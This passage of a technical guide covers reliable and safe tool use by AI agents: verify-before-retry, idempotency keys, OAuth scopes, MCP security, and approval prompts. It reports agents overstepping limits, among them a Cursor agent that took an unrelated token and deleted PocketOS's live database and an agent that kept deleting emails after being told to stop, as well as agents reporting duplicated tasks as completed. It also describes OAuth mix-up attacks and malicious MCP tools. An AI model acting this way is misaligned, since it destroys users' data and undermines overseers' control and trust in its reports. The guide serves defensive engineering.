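| Case | Example | What a plain retry may do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the action began | The mail server sends the email, but the connection breaks before it confirms | Send a second email |
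| Change not yet visible | The email has gone out, but a search of the sent folder doesn't find it for two minutes | Send a second email |
| Partial success | The client database adds an entry for the meeting but leaves the date blank | Add a second entry |
| Conflict with another change | Lee moves the meeting to Friday after the agent has read the calendar | Overwrite Lee's change |

If there is a conflict, the agent should read the event again and ask the user. Each Outlook event has a `changeKey` that changes with every edit, which helps the agent detect conflicts.

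### Checking before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues propose a method called verify-before-retry. Before the first attempt, the host prepares a postcondition and an idempotency key. The postcondition states what must be true in the outside system if the action has fully succeeded. The idempotency key is a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. (An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once.) The method then works as follows:

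1. The host sends the call with the key.
2. If the service clearly reports success or failure, the host passes that on to the model.
3. If the outcome is uncertain, the host waits briefly and then checks the postcondition, using only read actions.
4. If the answer is "done", the host reports success.
5. If the answer is "not done", the host sends the call again with the same key.
6. If the answer is "unknown", the host waits longer and checks again, up to a limit.

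In the published version, the host reports a failure when it reaches the limit. "Outcome unknown" would be more accurate, because the email may already have been sent. A user who reads that it failed may then send a second copy by hand.

The postcondition has to cover every part of the result. Suppose the assistant updates the client record by adding a meeting entry for Dana Weiss. The full postcondition would be:

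done = (entry exists) ∧ (client = `cl_207`) ∧ (start = 10 December 2026, 14:00, Berlin)

If the database creates the entry but fails before saving the date, a check for the entry alone returns "done", and the date stays blank. A check for both the entry and the date detects the problem, but repeating the whole call could create a second entry, so the host should fill in only the missing date. Someone has to write this kind of check, called a postcondition, for each kind of action, because software can't work it out from the call alone.

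### A thousand emails

Suppose an assistant tries to send 1,000 emails and 20 of the calls time out. Ten of those 20 emails have already gone out, and the other ten have failed.

- If the host never retries, ten people don't get their email.
- If it retries all 20 blindly, everyone gets the email but ten people get it twice.
- If it checks first and the check misses one sent message in ten, it finds nine of the ten sent emails and resends the other 11. One person gets a duplicate.
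- If the service also honours idempotency keys, it recognises that last repeat and doesn't send it.

The example assumes that the ten unsent emails had failed permanently. If three of them were still in a queue, the check would correctly find nothing, and retrying them without keys would create three more duplicates.

### The August 2026 experiment

Mansoor and colleagues tested their method in a simulated environment with one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. They ran each task 25 times with each method at each of three fault levels, 300 runs in total. The probability of a timeout was 5% at the low level, 20% at the medium and 35% at the high, and the other three kinds of fault also became more frequent.

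| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, check first | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

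Duplicates fell at every level, but for the customer task at the low and medium levels the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622). At the high level, a fifth of the runs with checking still contained a repeated action, which the success rate doesn't show because all of these runs counted as successes. A service that enforces stable keys should have prevented these repeats, so either the simulated tools didn't enforce the keys or some repeats carried a different key.

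The baseline agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the results show how much harm blind retries do, but not how much the method would improve an agent that already checks on its own.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers compared three versions on the customer task at the medium level. Blind retries had a success rate of about 58% and a duplicate rate of 42%. An agent that checked but never retried had 80% success and 20% duplicates, while the full method had 72% success and 28% duplicates. Most of the improvement came from checking, and each retry added another chance of a duplicate.

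### When the request is still on its way

Stronger models often check without being told to. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks with six services, including mail, billing and support tickets. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models did so in 18%. In these runs, all the models had instructions to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates became more common, mostly among the weaker models.

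When the request was still on its way, the same six models created duplicates in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and resent the request, and then the original arrived. Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within a time T when the original request is lost, which means it has to resend the request by then. If the original is instead delayed by more than T + λ, where λ is the time a change takes to become visible, every check before the second attempt gives the same result as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore resends it, and both requests take effect.

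If the service guarantees that a request takes effect within a time Δ or not at all, the host can wait Δ + λ after sending the request and then check whether it took effect. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds gave the right result in 43% of runs, and waiting 120 seconds did so in 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs, compared with 92% when every service accepted keys.

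In Li's standard setup, only two of the 11 kinds of write that needed protection accepted a key. The table shows how often four of the models created duplicates before and after Li extended keys to all 11.

| Fault | Keys on a few writes | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error, although the action succeeded | 21% | 6% |
| Batch half finished | 25% | 0% |
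| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The last fault gives no error, so the key has to be on the first attempt. Li also tested automatic retries in the client software, a common default that the model can't see. These retries reduced the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%, so developers should turn them off for writes without a key. Users can't rely on the agent's report to reveal duplicates, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

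### Building the key

The payment company Stripe stores the first result for each key and returns it whenever that key is reused, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. It stores errors too, so retrying with the same key after a server error returns the same error, and the agent still has to find out what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a test crashed the agent's software just after an action took effect. With keys and no later check, no action was duplicated, but the outcome remained unclear in all 100 cases.

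Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from four things:

key = hash(agent, type of action, inputs, time bucket)

A hash turns any text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. The time bucket is the current time rounded to a fixed interval, such as an hour. Rounding can cause two opposite errors. If the assistant first sends an email at 10:59:50 and the host recalculates the key for a retry at 11:00:20, the keys differ and the service sends the email twice. If the user deliberately asks for two identical reminders at 10:05 and 10:50, the keys match and the service drops the second reminder.

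Suppose a key includes a time bucket B seconds long, and a retry comes r seconds after the first attempt, where r is less than B. If the first attempt happens at a random moment, the retry has probability r/B of falling into the next bucket, where it gets a new key and can repeat the action. With a 30-second gap, that probability is 50% for one-minute buckets and 0.8% for one-hour buckets, but longer buckets merge more intended repeats. Storing the first attempt's key and reusing it for the retry avoids the duplicate, but intended repeats in the same bucket are still merged.

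In a live case on 1 May 2026, a proxy reported an error to an outside system although the agent service behind it had already started the requested run. Eight seconds later, the outside system sent the same request again. According to *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026), the developers now use a similar time limit, treating requests with the same sender and content as repeats if they arrive within 30 seconds of each other. This would catch the eight-second retry, but a later one could still start a second run, and two identical requests sent on purpose within 30 seconds would count as one.

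It is safer to create one key for each intended action, save it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. The payment company Adyen recommends a random identifier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) builds the key from the run and the step, as in `run-42/step-9`. Two intended reminders are separate steps, so they get separate keys. If an input needs to change, such as a time from 14:00 to 15:00, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises making sure that the original attempt did not succeed and is not still running before using a new key.

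The host should manage the key, because models don't always reuse it when they retry. In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, but both retries with a new key did. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the right key and an invalid one labelled "Candidate recovery key". It retried with the right key in only 10 of 40 cases, but in all 40 when no other key was present. The other two GPT-5.6 models always used the right key.

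MCP leaves it to developers to prevent duplicate actions, and its errors have no standard field showing whether a retry is safe. When a server requests more input during a call, the client supplies it by repeating the call, as TinyFish points out. A server that starts the work before requesting input may therefore do the work twice.

### Services that accept no key

A key prevents duplicate actions only if the service checks it. *UndoBench* (2026) compared agents on 12 workflows in which some services did not recognise repeated requests. The agents recovered from 33% of faults. When all the services recognised repeats, the agents recovered from 97%, with no duplicates in 960 runs.

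According to Google's *Create events*, a program can choose a new event's identifier itself, so that retrying a call that succeeded but seemed to fail doesn't create a second event. However, Google's *Calendar API . events* warns that the calendar may not always detect a repeated identifier when the event is created. Outlook has a `transactionId` field that also serves to prevent duplicate events.

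For email, the host can attach its own identifier to the message and search for that. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend this over matching titles, since an older message may have the same title. In Outlook, Microsoft allows the host to create a draft with the identifier in a custom property and then send that draft. If creating the draft times out, an extra copy does little harm because nobody receives it. If sending times out, the host looks for the identifier in the sent folder. It should do this even after a successful reply, because Microsoft notes that Outlook returns "202 Accepted" when it accepts the request, which may be before it finishes sending.

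Developers can also design the action so that repeating it does little harm. "Set the start to Thursday at 14:00" leaves the meeting at the same time however often it runs, while "move the meeting two hours later" shifts it again with each run. Repeating the first command may still send the attendees another notification.

If none of this works, the agent should tell the user that the outcome is uncertain. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 13% of writes they had no way to check, but 28% to 31% of unprotected writes they could check. They usually asked a person when they had no way to check, but when they could check, they relied on searches that couldn't show a delayed request.

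### Sending the email last

If the assistant follows the order of the user's request, it emails the attendees before it updates the client record. If the update then fails, the email has gone out but the task is only half finished. It is safer to find the meeting and the client record, move the meeting with notifications off, update the record and send the email last, because the email is the only step the assistant can't undo.

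The calendar can disrupt this order by sending emails itself. Google's *Events* warns that some emails may still go out when a program creates an event with notifications off. If a task has two irreversible steps, the one more likely to fail should usually come first, unless the other has to happen before it.

The order matters even more when the agent calls tools from code, because a program that crashes on its third call has already carried out the first two. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied such crashes in recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They estimate that 24.6% of the agents' recoveries did harm (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample repeated an action. The rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which a record of past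 calls can't prevent. If the program sends its email on the last line, a crash before that can't lead to a second email.

### Compensating actions

A compensating action repairs the effects of an earlier one. If the assistant invites Dana Okafor to a meeting meant for Dana Weiss, it can cancel the meeting and create a new one. But cancelling an Outlook meeting sends a message to all attendees, so Okafor gets two unwanted emails. Okafor may also have already read confidential details in the invitation.

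Zhu, Chen and colleagues treat compensation as a separate action that needs its own permission and can fail (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). If the cancellation times out, the host has to check whether it took effect, as with any other write. The host should also cancel only the event whose identifier it saved. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the task began.

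Zhu and colleagues also don't allow an agent to undo a step while a later step that depends on it is pending. If the assistant moves Dana's meeting back to Tuesday while the email announcing Thursday is still queued, attendees will then get an email with the wrong day.

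## Limiting what the connector is allowed to do

An agent often can't fully undo a mistake, so it helps to block the worst ones in advance. Every tool call reaches the outside service with a credential, and the service can refuse anything that credential doesn't permit, whatever the model has written.

### What the user grants at sign-in

Most connectors get their credential through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act in another service without knowing the user's password. For the office assistant's calendar, it works like this:

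1. The host opens the calendar's sign-in page in the user's browser and asks for certain scopes. A scope is a named set of operations, such as reading events or changing them.
2. The user signs in on that page, which lists the requested access and asks for consent.
3. The authorization server, the part of the service that handles sign-in, sends the browser back to the host with a one-time code.
4. The host exchanges the code for an access token, which works like a temporary key, and usually for a refresh token as well.
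5. The client attaches the access token to every request. The service checks that the token is valid and covers the operation.
6. When the access token expires, often after an hour, the host uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again.

The user can revoke access in the calendar's settings, which stops the refresh token from working. The current access token may still work until it expires, because some services check only its signature and expiry date.

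Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. The model does not need to see them, so the host should keep them out of the context window and any folder the agent can read.

Scopes often allow more than the task requires. Google's `calendar.events` scope lets a connector delete events as well as move them, and `gmail.compose` lets it send emails as well as draft them. A connector meant only to write drafts therefore relies on its developer to leave out the sending tool.

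Some assistants also ask for far more access than one task needs. Under the *Privacy Policy* (2026) of Instinct, a personal assistant, a user who links Google Workspace gives it access to Calendar, Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks. Users can also give Instinct their usernames and passwords for other accounts. A password has no scopes to limit what the assistant can do, and the user can revoke that access only by changing the password.

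### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An agent with all of a user's permissions can do things its instructions forbid, because instructions only influence what the model writes. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database this way on 24 April 2026.

A coding agent, the editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a delete request. The volume contained the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's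 backups. Railway recovered the data by Sunday.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's chief executive called it a "fully permission API token" in a statement to ABC News, quoted in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the token was long-lived and had account scope, the widest that Railway offers.

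Crane and Railway still disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token on Railway. Those tokens limit where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab mentions limits on particular operations only for OAuth. If the domains belonged to the live system, the holder of a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete its database.

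The model made serious errors by assuming without checking that the volume belonged only to staging, and by deleting something nobody had asked it to delete. When Crane asked why, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a version-control program, so that rule didn't literally cover a request to a hosting company. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can write a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the real cause.

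These errors destroyed the live database only because the agent had the access to do it. It could read a file containing a token that worked outside staging, and Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, although deletions made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. A hurried employee with that token could have done the same damage. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and the case supports this.

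Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects the agent can access. An agent can still misuse any destructive tool in the server's fixed set, and one with a command line can use other tokens it finds on disk. The claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### When the server has more rights than the person asking

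The PocketOS agent used rights that its owner had. A shared server can also give people access that they don't have themselves.

Suppose the connector to the firm's client database signs in with its own account, which can read every record. A trainee who isn't allowed to see Northgate's fees asks the assistant what the company pays. The request reaches the database from the connector's account, so the database returns the figure. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. In 1988, Norm Hardy described an early case in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user named that file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

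To prevent this, the server has to check on every call what the person making the request is allowed to do. Ideally, it signs in to the database on that person's behalf so that the database can apply its own rules. Forwarding the token the server received from the client is unsafe, because a service that accepts tokens issued for another service can't rely on them to control access.

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) gives a related example. Users gave GitHub's MCP server blanket access to act for them, which could include reading and writing to both public and private code repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private content into a public repository. Hostile text that reaches the model can exploit the same access.

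### Narrower access and what it costs

An agent with read-only access to a calendar can't move the wrong meeting, but the user has to make every change by hand. Read-only access to one system doesn't stop the agent from leaking data if it can write to another system. Shane Mac's finance agent could only read the bank accounts, but it posted the balances to Slack.

An agent can use the user's account or have its own. If it has its own, an administrator can restrict or block it without affecting the user, and can see in the service's log which of them made a change. However, a separate account takes more administration and sometimes needs another licence. The agent's emails would also come from an unfamiliar address, and it might not be able to move a meeting that the user organised. If many employees share one agent account, the confused deputy problem returns. For a personal assistant, the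 user's account with few scopes is usually the better compromise.

**Narrow or general database tools.** A tool that runs any database query can answer questions that its developer didn't foresee. It can also run this:

```sql
UPDATE clients SET next_meeting = '2026-12-10 14:00';
```

The statement has no condition that selects Dana Weiss, so an agent with full rights would overwrite every client's meeting date with Thursday's. A tool such as `set_next_meeting`, which takes one client identifier and one time, can change only one record per call, but somebody has to build such a tool for each job.

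**Row-level limits.** Many databases can restrict an account to certain rows and columns. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the rules could look like this:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (next_meeting) ON clients TO assistant;
ALTER TABLE clients ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_clients ON clients TO assistant
  USING (manager = current_setting('app.user'));
```

The first line allows the assistant's account to read client records but change only the meeting date. The rest limits the account to clients managed by the current user. The server stores that user's name in `app.user` before each query. If the user manages 60 clients, the faulty statement above now changes 60 dates instead of 4,000.

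These rules have two common gaps. If the model can write its own queries, it can also change `app.user`, so a connector with a general query tool needs a separate database login for each user. PostgreSQL also doesn't apply row rules to its administrators or, by default, to the table's owner, so a connector that signs in as the owner would still see every row. Developers can test for this by signing in as somebody who manages no clients and checking that a search returns nothing.

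Row limits can also make answers misleading. If the user asks how many of the firm's clients have no meeting in December, the assistant checks only those 60 clients and may present the count as the total for the firm. The tool's result should state whose records it covers.

**Short-lived tokens.** A token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in a file the next day. The token at PocketOS was long-lived. But a short lifetime doesn't stop an agent from misusing a token that is still valid, and nine seconds can be enough to do damage. The host also has to protect the refresh token, which lasts longer. If a refresh fails overnight, scheduled work stops until the user signs in again.

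**Keeping test data apart from live data** lets developers try out an agent on made-up clients without risking real ones. They have to keep the test copy up to date, though, and made-up data may lack awkward cases such as Dana's two records. The test and live systems also need separate credentials. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could reach a token for the live system.

Service providers can also narrow access for everyone at once, which puts some of the burden on outside developers. Developers and business customers complained that Google's new controls on how assistants access Workspace could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

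### Access for moving Dana's meeting

The table follows the safer order from earlier, with the email last.

| Step | Access to grant | What to leave out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting | Read events on the user's own calendar | Colleagues' calendars | The agent reads private appointments |
| Find the client record | Read the user's own clients | Other managers' clients | The agent picks the wrong Dana Weiss record |
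| Move the meeting | Change events on the user's own calendar | The tool for deleting events | The agent moves the wrong meeting |
| Update the client record | Change the meeting date in one record per call | All other fields, and deletion | The agent enters the wrong date |
| Email the attendees | Send email, with code limiting recipients to the event's attendees | Reading the mailbox | The right people get the wrong time |

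The service can't enforce all of these limits. Google's scope for events on calendars that the user owns includes deletion, so the host has to withhold the deletion tool. Google's `gmail.send` scope allows sending without reading, but it doesn't limit who receives the email, so the host's code has to check the addresses.

If the host has permission to send mail but not to read it, it can't check the sent folder before retrying when the mail server doesn't reply. Google's `gmail.metadata` scope gives access to labels and headers but not to the text of emails, so the host can put an identifier in a header and look for it in sent mail. The host's code can do this without offering the model a tool for reading mail. Without that tool, though, the model can't use an email from Weiss about a delay as a clue to which Dana the user meant, and may have to ask more often.

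### Checking who issued a sign-in response

An assistant that connects to many services may also send a credential to the wrong one. Suppose the user adds a meeting-notes connector that an attacker runs. The assistant opens the attacker's sign-in page, which immediately forwards the browser to the calendar's real consent screen, and the user approves. The calendar's authorization server sends a one-time code back to the assistant. But the assistant has recorded that it is signing in to the notes service, so it sends the code there, and the attacker can exchange it for access to the calendar.

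Model Context Protocol's maintainers call this a mix-up attack and consider it more common when one client connects to many servers. Since the protocol's July 2026 revision, authorization servers should include their identifier, `iss` (for "issuer"), in the response. Before exchanging the code, the client must compare this identifier with the issuer it recorded at the start. In the example, the response identifies the calendar's authorization server, but the client recorded the notes service's, so the sign-in stops.

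The protection is incomplete because the Model Context Protocol changelog requires clients to check the identifier only when it is present, so a calendar service that leaves it out is still exposed. The maintainers expect a future version to require clients to reject responses that omit it.

A second change concerns the credentials that identify the assistant itself, which it may receive when it registers with an authorization server. The client must store these credentials under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them and never use them with another. If a service changes its authorization server, the client has to register again. Without this rule, an attacker who took over a connector's server could point the client to a false authorization server, and the client might send it the real credentials.

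The revision also clarifies how scopes add up when a client asks for more access partway through its work. An assistant can therefore start with permission to read the calendar and request permission to change events only when the user wants to move one. The assistant may keep the extra access afterwards, so users or administrators should review it periodically.

These checks help credentials reach the right service but don't limit what the holder can do there. An assistant with far too much access passes all of them if the right issuer granted that access.

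### What the NSA recommends

NSA considers MCP's security too dependent on how carefully each developer implements it. Authorization is optional in the protocol, many servers omit sign-in altogether, and those that have it often don't distinguish between reading, changing and deleting. The main advice is:

- Group tools by the sensitivity of their data, and keep tools for health or financial records apart from those for public information.
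- Run servers that process private data locally where possible, and filter outgoing connections so that they can reach only approved addresses.
- Run each tool in a sandbox, and explicitly block the files and networks that it doesn't need.
- Check every input against its schema, its expected range and the context in which the tool will use it.
- Treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it to the next step.
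- Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or send them again later.
- Log every call with its inputs and the identities involved.
- Choose maintained servers, keep an inventory, install security fixes and scan the network for servers that run without sign-in or permission.

The agency doesn't measure how much each step reduces the risk, and a small firm may struggle to do all of them. Signing messages is especially hard because MCP doesn't provide for it, so the software at both ends needs an extension. For the office assistant, limiting access and blocking unapproved outgoing connections would probably come first, since they still help when the model makes a mistake.

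The NSA also points out that a server can gain new capabilities after a user has approved it, often without another request for consent. A host can catch some of these changes by saving the approved tool definitions and withholding any new or changed tool until someone has reviewed it, but this won't detect a change in the code behind an unchanged definition.

The guidance predates the July revision and refers to the November 2025 specification. Its warnings about hijacked MCP sessions apply less to the new version, which no longer has such sessions. But the agency also criticises the lack of binding rules on when tokens expire and how users revoke them, and the July changelog lists no new requirement for either. Anyone choosing a connector should therefore ask its operator how long tokens last and how quickly revocation takes effect.

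### Data that remains after disconnection

Revoking access stops the connector from fetching new data, but it doesn't delete what the connector has already copied. An email assistant may have stored messages, a search index and summaries on its own servers.

Instinct's policy treats disconnection and deletion separately, so disconnecting Gmail may not delete the mail Instinct has stored. Users can revoke access to Google Workspace in the settings or by telling the assistant. To delete the data that Instinct collected from Workspace, they can request deletion or delete their Instinct account.

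A developer can make this clearer by offering both choices on the disconnection screen and listing what the service has stored and when it will delete each part. To check whether deletion worked, a tester can disconnect the mailbox, request deletion, wait for the stated period and then ask the assistant about an old email in a new conversation. If the assistant can still quote the email, a copy remains. Otherwise, the developer still has to check the search index, logs and backups, because the company may have kept a copy that the assistant can no longer access.

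## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Even a connector with narrow access can email the wrong meeting time to the intended recipients. The host can guard against this by pausing for the user's approval, as Copilot does by default before every write. But people stop reading prompts that appear too often, so the host has to choose which actions justify an interruption.

The host's code has to enforce the pause for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting emails from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

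### Sorting actions by risk

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows whatever a rule permits, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether the agent can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. An office assistant's actions also affect other people, and it often has to guess what the user meant, so its host could use this procedure:

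1. If a rule forbids the action, block it.
2. If it's unclear which person, record or time the user meant, ask about that before proposing anything.
3. If the agent can't fully undo the action, or if anyone besides the user will notice it, ask for approval.
4. If a mistake could do serious damage before anyone noticed, ask for approval even if the agent can undo the action.
5. Run everything else and log it.

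| Action | Can the agent undo it? | Who else is affected? | What is at stake? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's calendar | There is nothing to undo | Nobody | Private appointments enter the context window | Run |
| Draft an email | Yes, by deleting the draft | Nobody until the user sends it | The user may send a wrong draft unread | Run |
| Send the email | No | The recipients | A wrong time or confidential text | Ask |
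| Invite an outsider to a meeting | Partly, but cancelling sends another email | The outsider and the other attendees | The outsider sees the title, notes and guest list | Ask, and point out that the person is an outsider |
| Delete client records | Only if the database keeps deleted records | Colleagues who use the records | The client's history | Ask for one record, block bulk deletion |

Doubt can change any of these decisions. The assistant can normally move a private appointment without asking for approval, but not if its search returned two matching appointments. The host can detect some doubt with code, for instance by checking whether the user named the target. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. When the request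 named its target, the agents proposed an action outside the permitted scope in at most 3% of cases. When the request gave only a range of ticket numbers, they did so in 34% to 63% of cases.

Few actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated almost a million tool calls made through the company's programming interface and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. About half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can restore most files. The share of irreversible calls is probably higher in office work, since one of the five calls in the request about Dana sends an email, which can't be taken back.

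### What a useful prompt shows

Suppose the assistant is ready to email the attendees. A poor prompt shows only the tool's name:

```text
Allow office-assistant to use send_email?
[Allow] [Deny]
```

The user can't tell from this who will get the email or what it contains. A better prompt shows both:

```text
Send this email? You can't recall it afterwards.

To:         dana@client.example (outside your firm)
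            lee@firm.example
Subject:    Contract review moved to Thursday
Text:       The contract review planned for Tuesday 8 December will
            now start on Thursday 10 December at 14:00, Berlin time.
Files:      none
You asked:  "Move this week's meeting with Dana to Thursday afternoon,
            email the attendees and update the client record."

[Send] [Edit] [Don't send]
```

For a database change, the prompt should show the old value, the new value and the number of records it will change. A user may not notice that a query lacks a condition, but "This will change 4,000 client records" makes the mistake obvious.

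The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before each call, but many prompts that do this are still hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

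In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the content of an approval prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different kind of prompt. Each participant judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. The actions came from email and calendar work, shared documents and purchasing.

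| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact tool inputs | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The inputs, the user's instructions and a log of all steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, plus a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The last version helps when an action looks harmless on its own. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. A request to send `report.csv` to the auditor looks fine unless the approval prompt also shows where the file's contents came from.

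Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have reduced harmful approvals further, but the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. Each group had only 20 people, and in real use far fewer than half of requests are harmful.

Hossain and colleagues also recommend taking the details from the recorded call rather than the agent's description of it, and checking again if the inputs change after the user's review. Otherwise, the user might approve an email to Lee that the host then sends to a mailing list.

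### Tool annotations

A host needs information about what each tool does to decide when to request a person's approval. MCP lets a server provide this information through four annotations. If the server omits one, the host should default to the more dangerous value.

| Annotation | What it states when true | Value if missing | How a host can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the prompt if true |
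| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite data, as opposed to only adding some | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | true | Treat results as possibly hostile if true |

A tool that only creates email drafts could carry these annotations:

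```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": false,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

It isn't idempotent because calling it twice creates two drafts.

A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have debated whether untrusted hints are useful. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but questioned what a client could do with a flag that might be false. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

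On the other side, the maintainers argue that a display title is useful even from an unknown server, since the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen. A company that runs its own servers can also base its rules on their annotations. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, the host can add a warning even though it can't trust the hint, because a false one wastes only a moment of the user's time. The host should never skip an approval prompt because of a hint from such a server.

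Annotations also describe a tool as a whole, but the risk often depends on the particular call. `send_email` has the same annotations whether the message goes to the user or to 500 clients. A tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with others. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering annotations that can change between calls.

A host can instead have a model classify the tools. Yan tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 on 120 tools that three people had labelled. When Yan simulated rules that banned one kind of action, such as deletion, the host let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The classifier also relied on names and descriptions written by the server's developer, so a dishonest developer might mislead it too.

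### How often people catch a bad action

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests may deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, though a plan gives them more to disagree with.

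In a more direct test, a research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue explains only part of this result, since more than 80% of testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. They also worked in a test environment, where nothing of their own was at risk. Anthropic commissioned the study while preparing to replace most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

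People did better in Yan's simulation of everyday tasks. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a day of email, appointments and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 60% of the time. They let the assistant call the airport in 88% of cases, permanently delete an old timesheet in 35%, and post publicly that the user was travelling in 21%. Participants may have approved some of these actions because they were happy to allow them, not because they weren't paying attention. The session also took only about 11 minutes, so it doesn't show how carefully people would read prompts after weeks of use.

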